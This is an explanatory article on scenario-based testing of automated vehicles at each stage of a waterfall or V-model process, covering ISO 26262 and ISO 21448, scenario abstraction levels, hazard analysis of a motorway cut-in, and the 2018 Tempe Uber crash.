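# Scenario-based testing of automated vehicles at each stage of a waterfall development process

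## The waterfall process, automated driving and the idea of a test scenario

In scenario-based testing, engineers put an automated vehicle, or a simulation of it, through chosen traffic situations to find out whether it drives safely. The older approach is to drive a great many kilometres and count what goes wrong. Researchers and car makers, many of them in publicly funded German and European projects, developed the scenario method in the 2010s because driving enough kilometres had become too expensive. The work starts long before the first test, with the decision about which situations the vehicle must handle. The stages of a waterfall process are a convenient way to show when each part of the work happens.

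### The waterfall and the V-model

In a waterfall process, developers work through stages in a fixed order, and each stage starts from the finished output of the one before. In the requirements stage, they decide what the product must do. In the design stage, they decide which parts will do it and how. In the implementation stage, they write the software and build the hardware, and in the verification stage, they test the result against the requirements.

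The waterfall process is usually traced to Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*. Royce drew on nine years of work, mostly on software for planning and controlling spacecraft missions. He wrote that a small program for in-house use needs two steps, analysis and coding, while a large one for a customer needs seven: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. His drawing of the seven steps as boxes descending the page became the standard picture of the waterfall process, though he did not use the word "waterfall".

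Royce also warned in the paper that the plain sequence "is risky and invites failure" because testing comes at the very end. Timing, storage and data transfer are hard to analyse exactly, so developers first observe them when the finished program runs. If the program then violates one of its limits, a small fix is not enough. The redesign is usually big enough to disrupt the requirements on which everything else is based, so the project has to start over, with an overrun of up to 100 percent in time or money.

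How much of the method this warning condemns is debatable. The book chapter *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* interprets it as applying only to the version with no feedback between steps, and Royce called his general approach "fundamentally sound". But he also complained that rework never stays between neighbouring steps, which is a problem even for the version that allows feedback between them. He wanted five additions: a rough program design before analysis, far more documentation, a pilot version (for example, 10 months of a 30-month project), carefully planned testing, and formal customer involvement during the project.

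Automotive engineers arranged the waterfall sequence in a V. The left branch runs down from general specifications to detailed ones, and the right branch runs back up through the tests, so that each specification step has a test step at the same level of detail. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, list the four levels of the car industry's main safety standard as vehicle, system, component and unit. For example, a vehicle-level specification might require the car to avoid a collision when another car cuts in. A lower-level specification would set how quickly the sensors must report that car, and one below it would define what a single tracking routine must compute. Testing would then begin with the routine and end with the whole car.

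The pairing lets a team plan each test while it writes the matching specification. But Royce's difficulty remains, because the most general decisions are made first and tested last, when they are most expensive to change.

### Two safety standards

According to its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, not the systems' nominal performance. Developers must describe the system and its surroundings, work out which malfunctions could hurt people in which situations, and rate each hazardous event. The rating combines how often the situation occurs, how severe the injuries could be, and how well the people involved could avert them. Developers derive safety requirements from these ratings and must then verify that the product meets them. The current edition dates from 2018. The ballot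 on a draft of the next edition's part on supporting processes opened on 14 October 2026.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning freedom from unreasonable risk where nothing has broken but the specification or the technology falls short. It applies, for example, when a radar works as intended but loses track of a car next to a metal barrier, whereas ISO 26262 covers a radar that stops sending. Under ISO 21448, developers must search for weaknesses in the specification or technology and the conditions that trigger them, improve or restrict the function, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has yet thought of.

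This second kind of problem grows with automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the car assists a human driver, who supervises it. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself in certain conditions, but doesn't need a human to take over within them. A Level 5 car can drive itself wherever a human could drive. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task without a supervising driver while engaged.

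The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD covers the roads, weather, speeds, traffic and other circumstances in which the system is designed to drive. For example, an ODD might be limited to motorways with separate carriageways, speeds up to 130 km/h and weather without snow. Other drivers often change lanes on such roads, so an ADS with this ODD has to cope with a slower car cutting in ahead of it.

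### Why counting kilometres fails

In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no worse than that, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (some 440 million kilometres) without a fatal failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

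That is the most optimistic estimate, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, and the developer wanted an 80% chance of demonstrating it at the same confidence level, the distance would rise to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. These figures are for vehicles that can drive anywhere. The calculation for a motorway system would have to use the death rate on motorways, which is lower than on other roads, so the distance would be even longer.

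Commercial fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars, so driving the required miles would take less time than it seemed in 2016. However, a fleet that gathers evidence by carrying passengers does so after release, and the developer needs that evidence beforehand. Claims about less severe events require fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would support the same kind of claim about injuries. A developer can manage that distance, but it would not be enough to support the claim about deaths.

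More hardware does not solve the other difficulty, which is that the calculation describes one vehicle in one environment, and both keep changing. Simon Burton, a safety director at the supplier Bosch, said in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that developers have to start again whenever they change the function or its environment. By his figure, based on German crash statistics, they would need 11.6 million collision-free kilometres to support a claim of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. Under a strict reading, they would have to drive that whole distance again after every change. After a small software update, a developer could argue that most of the old kilometres still count, but then the safety claim rests on that argument as much as on the driving. This problem recurs with every software change, and developers of automated vehicles change software all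 the time.

Driving long distances is also an inefficient way to test an automated vehicle. Most motorway kilometres contain nothing difficult, and a test fleet would have to drive for a long time before another car cut in dangerously close. Scenario-based testing creates such situations deliberately.

### Scenarios and test cases

A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time. It begins with an initial scene, which is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it and the relations between them, and continues through actions and events. In the cut-in, the initial scene is two cars in neighbouring lanes with the slower car in front, and the action is the slower car changing lane.

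A test case adds to a scenario the pass or fail criteria needed to judge whether the automated vehicle did well. Steimle and colleagues report frequent discussions about whether such criteria belong in the scenario itself, and recommend keeping them out. That seems right, because testers can then use the same cut-in to check for collisions in one test case and for uncomfortable braking in another.

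The word "scenario" caused trouble because people at different stages of development used it for very different things. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) went through the ISO 26262 process and asked what a scenario must look like to be useful at each step.

Early in development, the people who use scenarios are human experts. They describe what the system is for, then look for combinations of a driving situation and a malfunction that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle cutting in when the brakes do not respond. They rate these combinations by discussing them, so they need scenarios in ordinary language. But experts from different fields use words differently and go into different amounts of detail. Menzel and colleagues therefore ask for a "semi-formal" description, which uses an agreed and organized vocabulary.

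Developers come next, and they need physical quantities, which are more than a verbal description gives them. "Keep a safe distance" becomes a technical requirement only when someone states the distance in metres. Developers need ranges of these quantities because the system has to work throughout a range. They can also divide a range into safe and unsafe parts, or use it to mark the limits of the system's abilities. All this has to be in a formal notation that software can process.

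Tests need exact values because a test bench, whether a simulator or a physical rig, cannot run a range of values, and because nobody could repeat the test without them. ISO 26262 calls for every test case to specify, among other things, the environmental conditions, the input data over time and the expected behaviour. The input data is the hardest of these to specify, because every quantity that matters to the system under test needs a value at every moment, and the values must be consistent. If the simulated camera shows a car 20 metres ahead, for example, the simulated radar must show it there too. The values must also be in a file that a machine can read efficiently.

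These demands conflict in two ways. No single notation suits both people and machines, because machines handle prose badly and people cannot read compact data files. The developer also wants the values left open, while the tester has to specify them. Menzel and colleagues concluded that one form of scenario could not serve everyone and proposed three levels of abstraction.

- A **functional scenario** describes the situation in words, using a consistent vocabulary for the things in it and the relations between them.
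- A **logical scenario** describes it by parameters with ranges of values. Probability distributions for the parameters are optional, and so are correlations or numerical conditions that link them.
- A **concrete scenario** gives every parameter one value, so that a test bench can run it.

For the cut-in, the functional scenario might be "On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car in the right lane cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle, which is driving in the left lane." An expert can discuss that sentence and produce variants by replacing "car" with "truck" or "straight" with "curved". The other two levels express the scenario in numbers, and the numbers below are illustrative.

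| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 22 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the car that cuts in | 14 to 32 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap when that car crosses the lane marking | 5 to 80 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s | 4 s |
| Condition | The car that cuts in is slower | Met: closing speed 10 m/s |

To get from the first level to the second, someone has to decide which parameters each word stands for. "Cuts in" becomes a gap and a duration. "Slower" becomes a condition on the two speeds, because their ranges overlap and would otherwise allow combinations in which the other car pulls away. Getting from the second level to the third means picking a value for each parameter. Ten values for each of the four parameters give up to 10,000 concrete scenarios, and because the ranges are continuous, more values can always be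 added. Menzel and colleagues mention established ways of picking representative values, such as testing at the edges of a range, but note that these methods do not establish how much testing is enough.

The concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has a pass/fail criterion. The criterion could compare the ADS with a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver uses 7.5 metres of the gap while reacting and a little over 8 metres while braking, for a total of just under 16 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, the reference driver avoids the collision, so an ADS that hits the other car fails the test.

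The proposal by Menzel and colleagues rests on an argument and one worked example, in which a car follows a truck through a motorway bend. They deliberately used few parameters in the example and said that real scenarios would need many more. They also said that the tools for writing functional scenarios and converting them into concrete ones had yet to be developed. The three terms still caught on, and three years later Steimle and colleagues adopted the definitions word for word. They also noted that other researchers had already proposed a fourth level, between the functional and the logical, to express causal relations.

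### What has to be true for the method to work

A vehicle can pass 10,000 clearly defined cut-in tests and still be dangerous if, for example, the parameter ranges were wrong or the simulator was unrealistic. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) set out to collect the assumptions on which the method depends. They argued that the existing approach, which combines ISO 26262 and the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 with distance-based testing, stops being feasible at Level 3, and that scenario-based testing can fill the gap only if the reasoning holds at every step. They aimed to list the points for which a developer needs evidence before the test results can support official approval of a vehicle.

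Neurohr and colleagues took the steps from two research projects, PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3. The first two are scenario elicitation, which means choosing the scenarios, and requirement elicitation, which means choosing the safety requirements. Test derivation turns these into test cases, which are run in test execution and whose results are assessed in test evaluation. The outcome is used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neurohr and colleagues left the safety case for later work. For the other steps, they reviewed the literature and arrived at 16 considerations, three of which apply to the process as a whole. The table shows where the considerations fall in a waterfall process.

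| Step in Neurohr and colleagues | What needs evidence | Waterfall stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process (3) | Scenario terms and file formats are clear and expressive enough | Design and implementation |
| | Where testers assume that small changes in a scenario have small effects, the assumption holds | Verification |
| | The process can adapt when the real world changes | Return to earlier stages |
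| Scenario elicitation (4) | Experts work systematically, with automated support; they identify all relevant phenomena; recorded data is representative; the set of scenario classes is complete, or each omission has a reason | Requirements; the use of data to set parameter ranges falls in design |
| Requirement elicitation (2) | Requirements are correct, consistent, complete and valid; testers can measure whether the vehicle meets them | Requirements |
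| Test derivation (4) | Reducing ranges to single values does not discard valuable tests; criticality metrics are valid; their thresholds are suitable; the search for critical cases is systematic | Verification |
| Test execution (1) | The simulation, its models and their interactions match reality | Verification, with first runs in implementation |
| Test evaluation (2) | Combined results support the safety case; claims about coverage rest on sound statistics | Verification |

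A criticality metric measures how close a run came to harm, as a number computed from that run. The simplest is time to collision. In the concrete cut-in, a 20-metre gap that closes at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of two seconds.

The 16 points are one research group's judgement, and the group says the list is not exhaustive. A team can meet some of them, such as the demand for consistent requirements, by working carefully, but others may be impossible to meet fully. For example, Neurohr and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove experts have thought of every relevant phenomenon on the road. Even the demand for clear terms, which seems simple, was unmet when they wrote, because the forerunner of ISO 21448 used logical scenarios in the test phase where Menzel and colleagues used concrete ones.

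The right-hand column is a way of ordering the points. Neurohr and colleagues sorted them by step of the test process and did not have a waterfall in mind. Design and implementation take up so little of the table because their framework describes how to test a vehicle and includes hardly anything about how to build one. Few developers work in a strict waterfall anyway. Burton describes development as a loop of building, testing and fixing, and according to Steimle and colleagues, even the phases within testing overlap in practice.

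## Requirements stage: deciding which situations the vehicle must handle

The requirements stage starts with a description of the service a developer wants to offer, such as a car that drives itself on motorways while its occupants read. From this, the developer works out the ODD and then a list of functional scenarios. The developer has to make this list before defining safe behaviour, because they can only write safety criteria for situations they have identified.

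Later tests are unlikely to reveal a situation missing from the list, because verification compares the vehicle with its requirements. If the developer of the motorway system forgot that other cars cut in, no test case would include a cut-in, and the vehicle could pass every test.

### From the service to the ODD

ISO 34503, a standard published in 2023, provides a common structure for describing an ODD. Developers sort the operating conditions into three branches. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its lanes and junctions, and structures like tunnels. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed. Each branch divides into narrower headings, and the developer states which conditions the ODD includes and which it excludes. For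 the motorway system, part of the result might look like this:

| Branch | Included | Excluded | What it means for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways with separate carriageways | Toll plazas | Drivers change lane at slip roads and where lanes end |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night, dry and wet roads | Snow | Low sun or spray may hide the other car |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, trucks and motorcycles; own speed up to 130 km/h | Pedestrians and cyclists | A truck may cut in at a much lower speed than a car |

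Some exclusions are easier to enforce than others. The developer can prevent the system from engaging in snow, but cannot prevent people from climbing out of broken-down cars. Testing therefore has to cover the ODD's boundary too. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, argue that testers need scenarios from both inside and outside the ODD to find out whether the system can tell if it is inside.

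An ODD lists conditions but no events. An ODD that includes motorways and cars allows for a cut-in, but someone still has to think of the cut-in or find it in a recording.

### Experts and recordings

Experts can start from documents such as the laws, regulations, system specifications and existing scenario collections that Neurohr and colleagues mention. Traffic law is a productive source because each rule suggests at least two situations, one in which people obey it and one in which they don't. For example, a rule that drivers must leave enough room when they change lanes suggests a situation in which a driver cuts in too close.

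Experts can go beyond the cases that come to mind by putting their knowledge into an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them. *Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes ontologies that cover road types, traffic rules, vehicle behaviour and weather. If an ontology records that trucks are vehicles and that vehicles can enter a motorway from a slip road, software can generate a scenario in which a truck cuts in from a slip road.

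DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport, recommends a similar combination for automated transport services in *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022). Experts combine a road layout, an intended manoeuvre, a hazard, and something that makes the hazard harder to deal with, such as poor grip or a vehicle blocking the view. One combination would be a straight motorway, lane following, a slower car cutting in, and low sun. The aim is to avoid leaving out rare but severe scenarios just because nobody has encountered them. However, the method can produce too many combinations to be practical. With 20 layouts, 10 manoeuvres, 30 hazards and 10 complications, there would be 60,000, most of them uninteresting or impossible.

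Data methods work in the opposite direction, from particular events to general descriptions. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023), a survey, distinguishes six ways of acquiring scenarios. In one of these, extraction, software searches recorded driving for chosen features. To find cut-ins, for example, it might search for every moment when a vehicle crosses into the recording car's lane less than 80 metres ahead. Each match is a concrete scenario with its own speeds and gap. Developers then group similar matches and name the group, which makes it a functional scenario. The recorded values also help developers set parameter ranges in the design stage.

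A search rule finds only the kinds of scenario its author anticipated. Schütt and colleagues also report work with autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar traffic less accurately than familiar traffic, so a large reconstruction error may indicate a new kind of scenario.

Crash records are another source of scenarios, all of which describe dangerous situations. Researchers have extracted scenarios from crash videos and from the text of police reports, and one group derived typical collisions between cars and two-wheelers from 216 accident scenarios. However, Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, objects that crash records are biased towards the difficulties of human drivers. An ADS can fail in ways that people don't, and records of human driving are unlikely to include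 those failures. In one of Zhu's examples, the software mistakes a gantry over the road for a wall, the car brakes, and the vehicle behind runs into it.

### The cut-in in a hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, experts take a functional scenario and ask what harm could follow if the vehicle doesn't behave as its designers intended. They work through a fixed list of guide words, a technique from the chemical industry, so that they don't have to rely on inspiration. Zhu's list includes "not provided", "too late", "too early", "too much", "too little" and "falsified" (the vehicle performs a different manoeuvre).

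In the cut-in, the intended behaviour is to brake to the other car's speed. With the gap of 20 metres and the closing speed of 10 m/s, the guide words lead to these deviations:

| Guide word | What the automated vehicle does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not brake | Hits the other car after 2 s, at 10 m/s |
| Too late | Brakes at 6 m/s², but only after 1.5 s | Hits it at about 6 m/s |
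| Too little | Brakes after 0.75 s, but only at 3 m/s² | Hits it at 5 m/s |
| Too much | Brakes to a standstill | A following car hits it from behind |
| Falsified | Moves into the right lane | Hits a vehicle there |

Under ISO 26262, the team assumes that a malfunction, such as a fault in the brake controller, causes the deviation. It then rates the hazardous event for exposure (up to E4), severity (up to S3) and controllability (up to C3). Cut-ins happen on almost every motorway trip, which points to E4. For a collision at 10 m/s with no braking, the team might choose S2, meaning severe injuries that people will probably survive. Nobody in the car is supervising, and the other driver can do little, so controllability gets the worst rating, C3. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of C, the second strictest of four levels that determine how rigorous the development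 must be.

The result depends on how the team describes the situation. "A car cuts in 20 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s" covers a rarer situation than "a car cuts in", so a team that uses the more specific description could justify E3. That would lower the level to B, although the car and the fault are the same. Under ISO 26262, developers should not choose a level of detail that lowers the rating inappropriately, but deciding what is appropriate takes judgement. Controllability also becomes less informative with automation. In a car with a supervising driver, it separates the faults the driver can correct from the rest. In an ADS, most faults that threaten the occupants are rated C3.

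### The same cut-in with nothing broken

Harm can arise even when every component works, for example when the sun is low and shines straight into the camera. Zhu describes how this happens using the terms of ISO 21448. A triggering condition, here the glare, exposes a functional insufficiency, such as software that needs the camera to confirm what the radar has detected. This results in hazardous behaviour, here the vehicle braking after 1.5 seconds. The behaviour leads to a collision only in combination with the rest of the scenario, here the slower car 20 metres ahead.

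The deviation is again "too late", but the backup part that protects against a fault would not help here, because a second camera pointing the same way would suffer from the same glare. The developer could instead add a different kind of sensor, make the vehicle slow down when the camera image is poor, or exclude low sun from the ODD.

Glare is a triggering condition only for some designs. Zhu notes that it may dazzle a camera-based system but not affect one based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This is a problem for a waterfall process, because the SOTIF analysis is part of the requirements stage, before the design exists. Zhu's experts worked with a general breakdown of driving into sensing, planning and acting, and some of them found it hard to connect hazards to such vague functions. A team can start the analysis in the requirements stage but has to repeat it after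 choosing the sensors.

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation for motorway-type roads, lists difficulties in a way that depends less on the design. It divides them into three kinds, which match the vehicle's tasks of perception, decision and control.

- **Perception disturbances** impair what the sensors measure, as glare, spray or a truck blocking the view can do.
- **Traffic disturbances** come from the movements of other road users in a given road layout. The cut-in is one of these.
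- **Vehicle-control disturbances** act on the car's motion, as a crosswind or a slippery surface can do.

Experts can then combine the cut-in with a disturbance from each of the other two kinds. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the reference driver needs 7.5 metres to react and 12.5 metres to brake, which uses up the entire 20-metre gap. The three kinds also support an argument for completeness, since any difficulty in the surroundings has to affect the vehicle through perception, decision or control. But that argument covers only the top-level categories, so a team could still omit glare from the perception disturbances.

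### Whether experts work systematically and identify everything relevant

Neurohr and colleagues want evidence that experts work systematically and have automated support, because people cannot go through all the combinations in an open environment. Zhu's method, scenario-based hazard and fault analysis, describes in detail how experts can work systematically. They divide a scenario into phases according to what the automated vehicle intends to do. For each phase, they look up the possible deviations in a table and keep the hazardous ones. Then they fill in a grid for each hazardous deviation, with scenario elements on one side and ADS functions on the other. In each cell, they ask whether the element could make the function fail in a way that produces the deviation. For late braking in the cut-in, one cell would pair sunlight with the camera.

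Zhu tried the method in four workshops with 16 function developers and test engineers. They analysed ten scenarios from 192 minutes of video recorded by a manually driven car in Hamburg. The experts found 122 difficult conditions, including remnants of yellow lane markings, a parked vehicle with an open door, and a truck with an open back. Only 15 of the 122 appeared in more than one scenario. Zhu takes this as a sign that the analysis identifies conditions specific to each scenario. It also means that the list was far from complete, and that an eleventh scenario would probably have added more. The conditions fell into eight broad, recurring groups, such as occlusion, road condition and ambiguous traffic guidance.

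In the last workshop, the experts found 20 conditions by analysing a scenario with the full method, in a session scheduled for 100 minutes. They then found 43 using only the grid, with no scenario, in a session scheduled for 20 minutes. Having just practised on the scenario may have helped them, and some of the 43 conditions may have been more obvious. Still, the result gives some support to one participant's complaint of a "big overhead", and it is unclear how much of the method's benefit comes from the grid. No second group analysed the same scenarios without the method, so the workshops cannot show that using it identifies more conditions than ordinary discussion would.

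Software can do parts of this work. Zhu suggests using it to recognize manoeuvres in recorded data, and a program could also look up the deviations. An expert still has to judge each cell. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys, emphasizing generative AI methods from 2023 to 2025, and found that coverage of ODD-specific scenarios was still insufficient.

The demand that experts identify all relevant phenomena is stricter, because a careful procedure can still miss some. The best available aid is a checklist that covers the whole scene. Zhu uses a model with six layers, as do Schütt and colleagues. The layers are the road, roadside structures and signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages. A team can spot a gap when it has written nothing under one of the layers.

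The layers also allow a comparison between Zhu's expert workshops and published scenario generation methods. In the workshops, temporary changes were the second most productive layer, after moving objects. In the literature that Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed, scenario generation methods covered temporary changes least on average. They covered moving objects most, especially the methods based on data or optimization. Zhu acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds may have influenced the workshop results, but a developer who relies on published generation methods should still check roadworks separately.

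A checklist cannot prove completeness, so Zhu proposes deciding when to stop by how much of the ODD the analysed scenarios cover. This is practical, but it cannot reveal gaps in the ODD description itself. If the description has no heading for reflections from a guardrail, a team can reach full coverage without considering them.

### Whether recordings represent the ODD

A developer who mines recordings has to argue that they represent the ODD. According to Neurohr and colleagues, this means justifying where to record, which objects and relations to record, and which sensors are accurate enough. For example, cut-ins recorded on a straight stretch of motorway are weak evidence of how vehicles cut in on a stretch with short slip roads. A recording format that stores vehicles only as boxes with a position and a speed cannot represent an open door or a low sun.

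Explicit reasons for each choice, which a reviewer can check, are the best answer so far, but they do not help much with rare events. Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once in a million kilometres on average. A recording of 100,000 kilometres would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to record about 3 million kilometres. Data collection can therefore require the long driving distances that scenario-based testing is supposed to avoid, although a recording remains useful after the software changes. Good data on rare but critical events is scarce, according to seven of the studies that Zhou and colleagues compared.

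Recordings from an automated vehicle also leave out any object that its sensors missed. Zhu used data from Volkswagen test cars in Hamburg to reconstruct situations in which a safety driver had to take over. In one left turn, the car's perception software listed 163 objects, of which only three mattered: two cyclists and the car behind. Zhu's program filters out irrelevant objects, removes ones that were never there, and fills in the paths of objects that the sensors lost for a while, but it cannot restore an object that they never detected. If glare hides a car throughout its cut-in, the recording contains no cut-in, so it lacks the scenario that the developer most needs. Cameras on drones or bridges avoid this problem, but each covers only a short stretch of road.

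### Whether the scenario classes are complete

Finally, the developer divides everything that can happen into classes, each with a functional scenario such as the cut-in. Neurohr and colleagues ask for an argument that the classes cover the whole space, or a reason for each class left out. The developer can easily make a complete division by logic alone, for example into "a vehicle enters the lane ahead" and "no vehicle enters the lane ahead", but these classes are too broad to guide anyone. Narrower classes are more useful, but it is harder to show that they cover everything.

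Neurohr and colleagues add that well-founded omissions reduce the amount of testing, whereas a complete division does not. The developer of the motorway system might leave out oncoming traffic because the carriageways are separate. That reason is plausible, but drivers occasionally enter a motorway in the wrong direction. To justify the omission well, the developer would estimate how often this happens and state what the vehicle does if it happens.

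Schütt and colleagues note that EU rules in force since August 2022 require developers to use a minimum set of traffic scenarios where these are relevant to the ODD. This gives all developers a common starting point, but a developer who uses only these scenarios has no argument that the vehicle can handle the rest of the ODD.

Birkemeyer and colleagues investigated whether published methods for generating scenarios could meet the demands of ISO 21448. They derived two requirements from the standard. The scenarios must cover the ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they must help reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, especially unknown ones. They searched two digital libraries and Google Scholar for work published before 2023 and found 892 articles. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not fit their criteria, 159 remained. Two researchers carried out each step independently.

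The methods fall into five groups. Data-driven methods, the largest group, derive scenarios from recordings. Optimization-based methods search for the parameter values that make a scenario most dangerous. Combinational methods assemble scenarios systematically from small parts, and expert-based methods use human knowledge. Random methods pick values by chance, but this group was too small to assess.

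None of the other four met both requirements. Data-driven methods produce realistic scenarios but depend heavily on what is in the data. Optimization-based methods find dangerous scenarios, but they concentrate on the movements of other road users and can keep finding the same kind of danger. Combinational methods cover the conditions more evenly but do not target dangerous scenarios. Experts can include anything they think of but cannot produce large numbers of scenarios. When the reviewers checked for completeness, they found that every automated method that addressed all parts of a scenario left out some elements, such as gravel, snow, motorcycles or yellow lane markings. They recommend combining the techniques and developing a way to measure the quality of a set of scenarios.

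This verdict is too harsh for a motorway system. The check for missing elements assumes a vehicle that can drive anywhere, although the reviewers accept that a method can cover a limited ODD. They also define scenario generation as the step from logical to concrete scenarios, which comes after choosing the classes, so their results apply only indirectly to the requirements stage. About 10% of the methods already combined several techniques, but the reviewers classified each by its main technique. The review therefore gives little evidence on whether the combination it recommends would work.

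### A missing requirement: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A developmental ADS was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, Uber allowed the system to drive on mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow, and the crash happened within those limits.

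The software predicted where road users would go partly by assigning each one a goal suited to its type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following that lane. A pedestrian near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but a pedestrian elsewhere had no explicit goal, so the assigned goals did not account for people who cross between crosswalks. According to the NTSB, the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

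In the Tempe crash, the software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later to "bicycle". At each switch, it discarded her previous positions, so it usually treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, the system then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and relied on the operator to act. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

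A requirement to handle pedestrians away from crosswalks would have addressed the missing goal, but perhaps not the changing classification. The list would have needed a more specific scenario for that, such as a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. After the crash, Uber made crossing between crosswalks a possible goal and had the software keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the ADS recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation does not show how much the new goal contributed.

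The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

Someone working only from traffic law could easily have missed this scenario, since the pedestrian broke the law by crossing there. It was easier to find on site, where the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (about 116 metres) away and the wide central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs that prohibited crossing. When the city counted pedestrians on that stretch three months later, it recorded 66 in one day, though an event nearby may have raised the number. For this reason, DGITM recommends analysing each route separately to find the places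 where a hazard is more frequent than the general description of the ODD suggests.

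## Requirements stage: stating what counts as safe behaviour

After listing the functional scenarios the vehicle must handle, the developer writes safety requirements that define how it should behave in each one, starting from the harms identified in the hazard analysis. Each requirement needs an acceptance criterion, which is a measurable quantity with a limit that separates a pass from a fail. If the criterion is good, independent testers will reach the same verdict on the same run.

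Neurohr and colleagues consider scenarios an ideal starting point for acceptance criteria at Level 3 and above. They want evidence that the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and valid, and that testers can measure whatever the requirements mention.

### Repairing "keep a safe distance"

"Keep a safe distance" is a bad requirement because two testers can watch the same run and disagree about whether the vehicle met it. With a numeric minimum, a tester can decide from the vehicle's speed and its distance to the car ahead. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, sets such a minimum. In the 2021 text, as the legal database Lexploria reproduces it, the minimum following distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed. The time gap is 1.2 seconds at 20 km/h, which gives a distance of 6.7 metres, and 1.6 seconds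 at 60 km/h, which gives 26.7 metres.

The revised requirement still fails when another driver cuts in, because that driver sets the gap. At 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.6 seconds would require the vehicle to stay 48 metres behind the car ahead. If a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, the vehicle breaches the requirement before it can react. The requirement therefore needs an exception, such as "After a cut-in, the vehicle must restore the gap within 20 seconds, braking at no more than 3 m/s² unless a collision threatens." The phrase "a collision threatens" also needs a numerical definition.

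### Correct, complete, consistent and valid

A requirement is correct if the text matches what its writers meant. Small details can cause a mismatch, such as when testers measure the gap. In the concrete cut-in, they measure it when the other car crosses the lane marking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the point when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the consumer testing programme Euro NCAP measures it when the other vehicle has finished changing lane. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the 20-metre gap has shrunk to 17 metres by the time the car is 30 cm into the lane. Unless someone brakes, the two cars collide before it reaches the middle of the lane. An engineer who copies "a time to collision of two seconds" from one rule book into another has therefore written a different requirement.

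Completeness means the requirements cover all the safety goals. "Do not hit the car that cuts in" is incomplete, because a vehicle could obey it by braking to a standstill and still be hit from behind. Consistency means no two requirements contradict each other. The original following-distance rule also fails this test, because restoring 48 metres at once would take hard braking, which a passenger-comfort rule may forbid.

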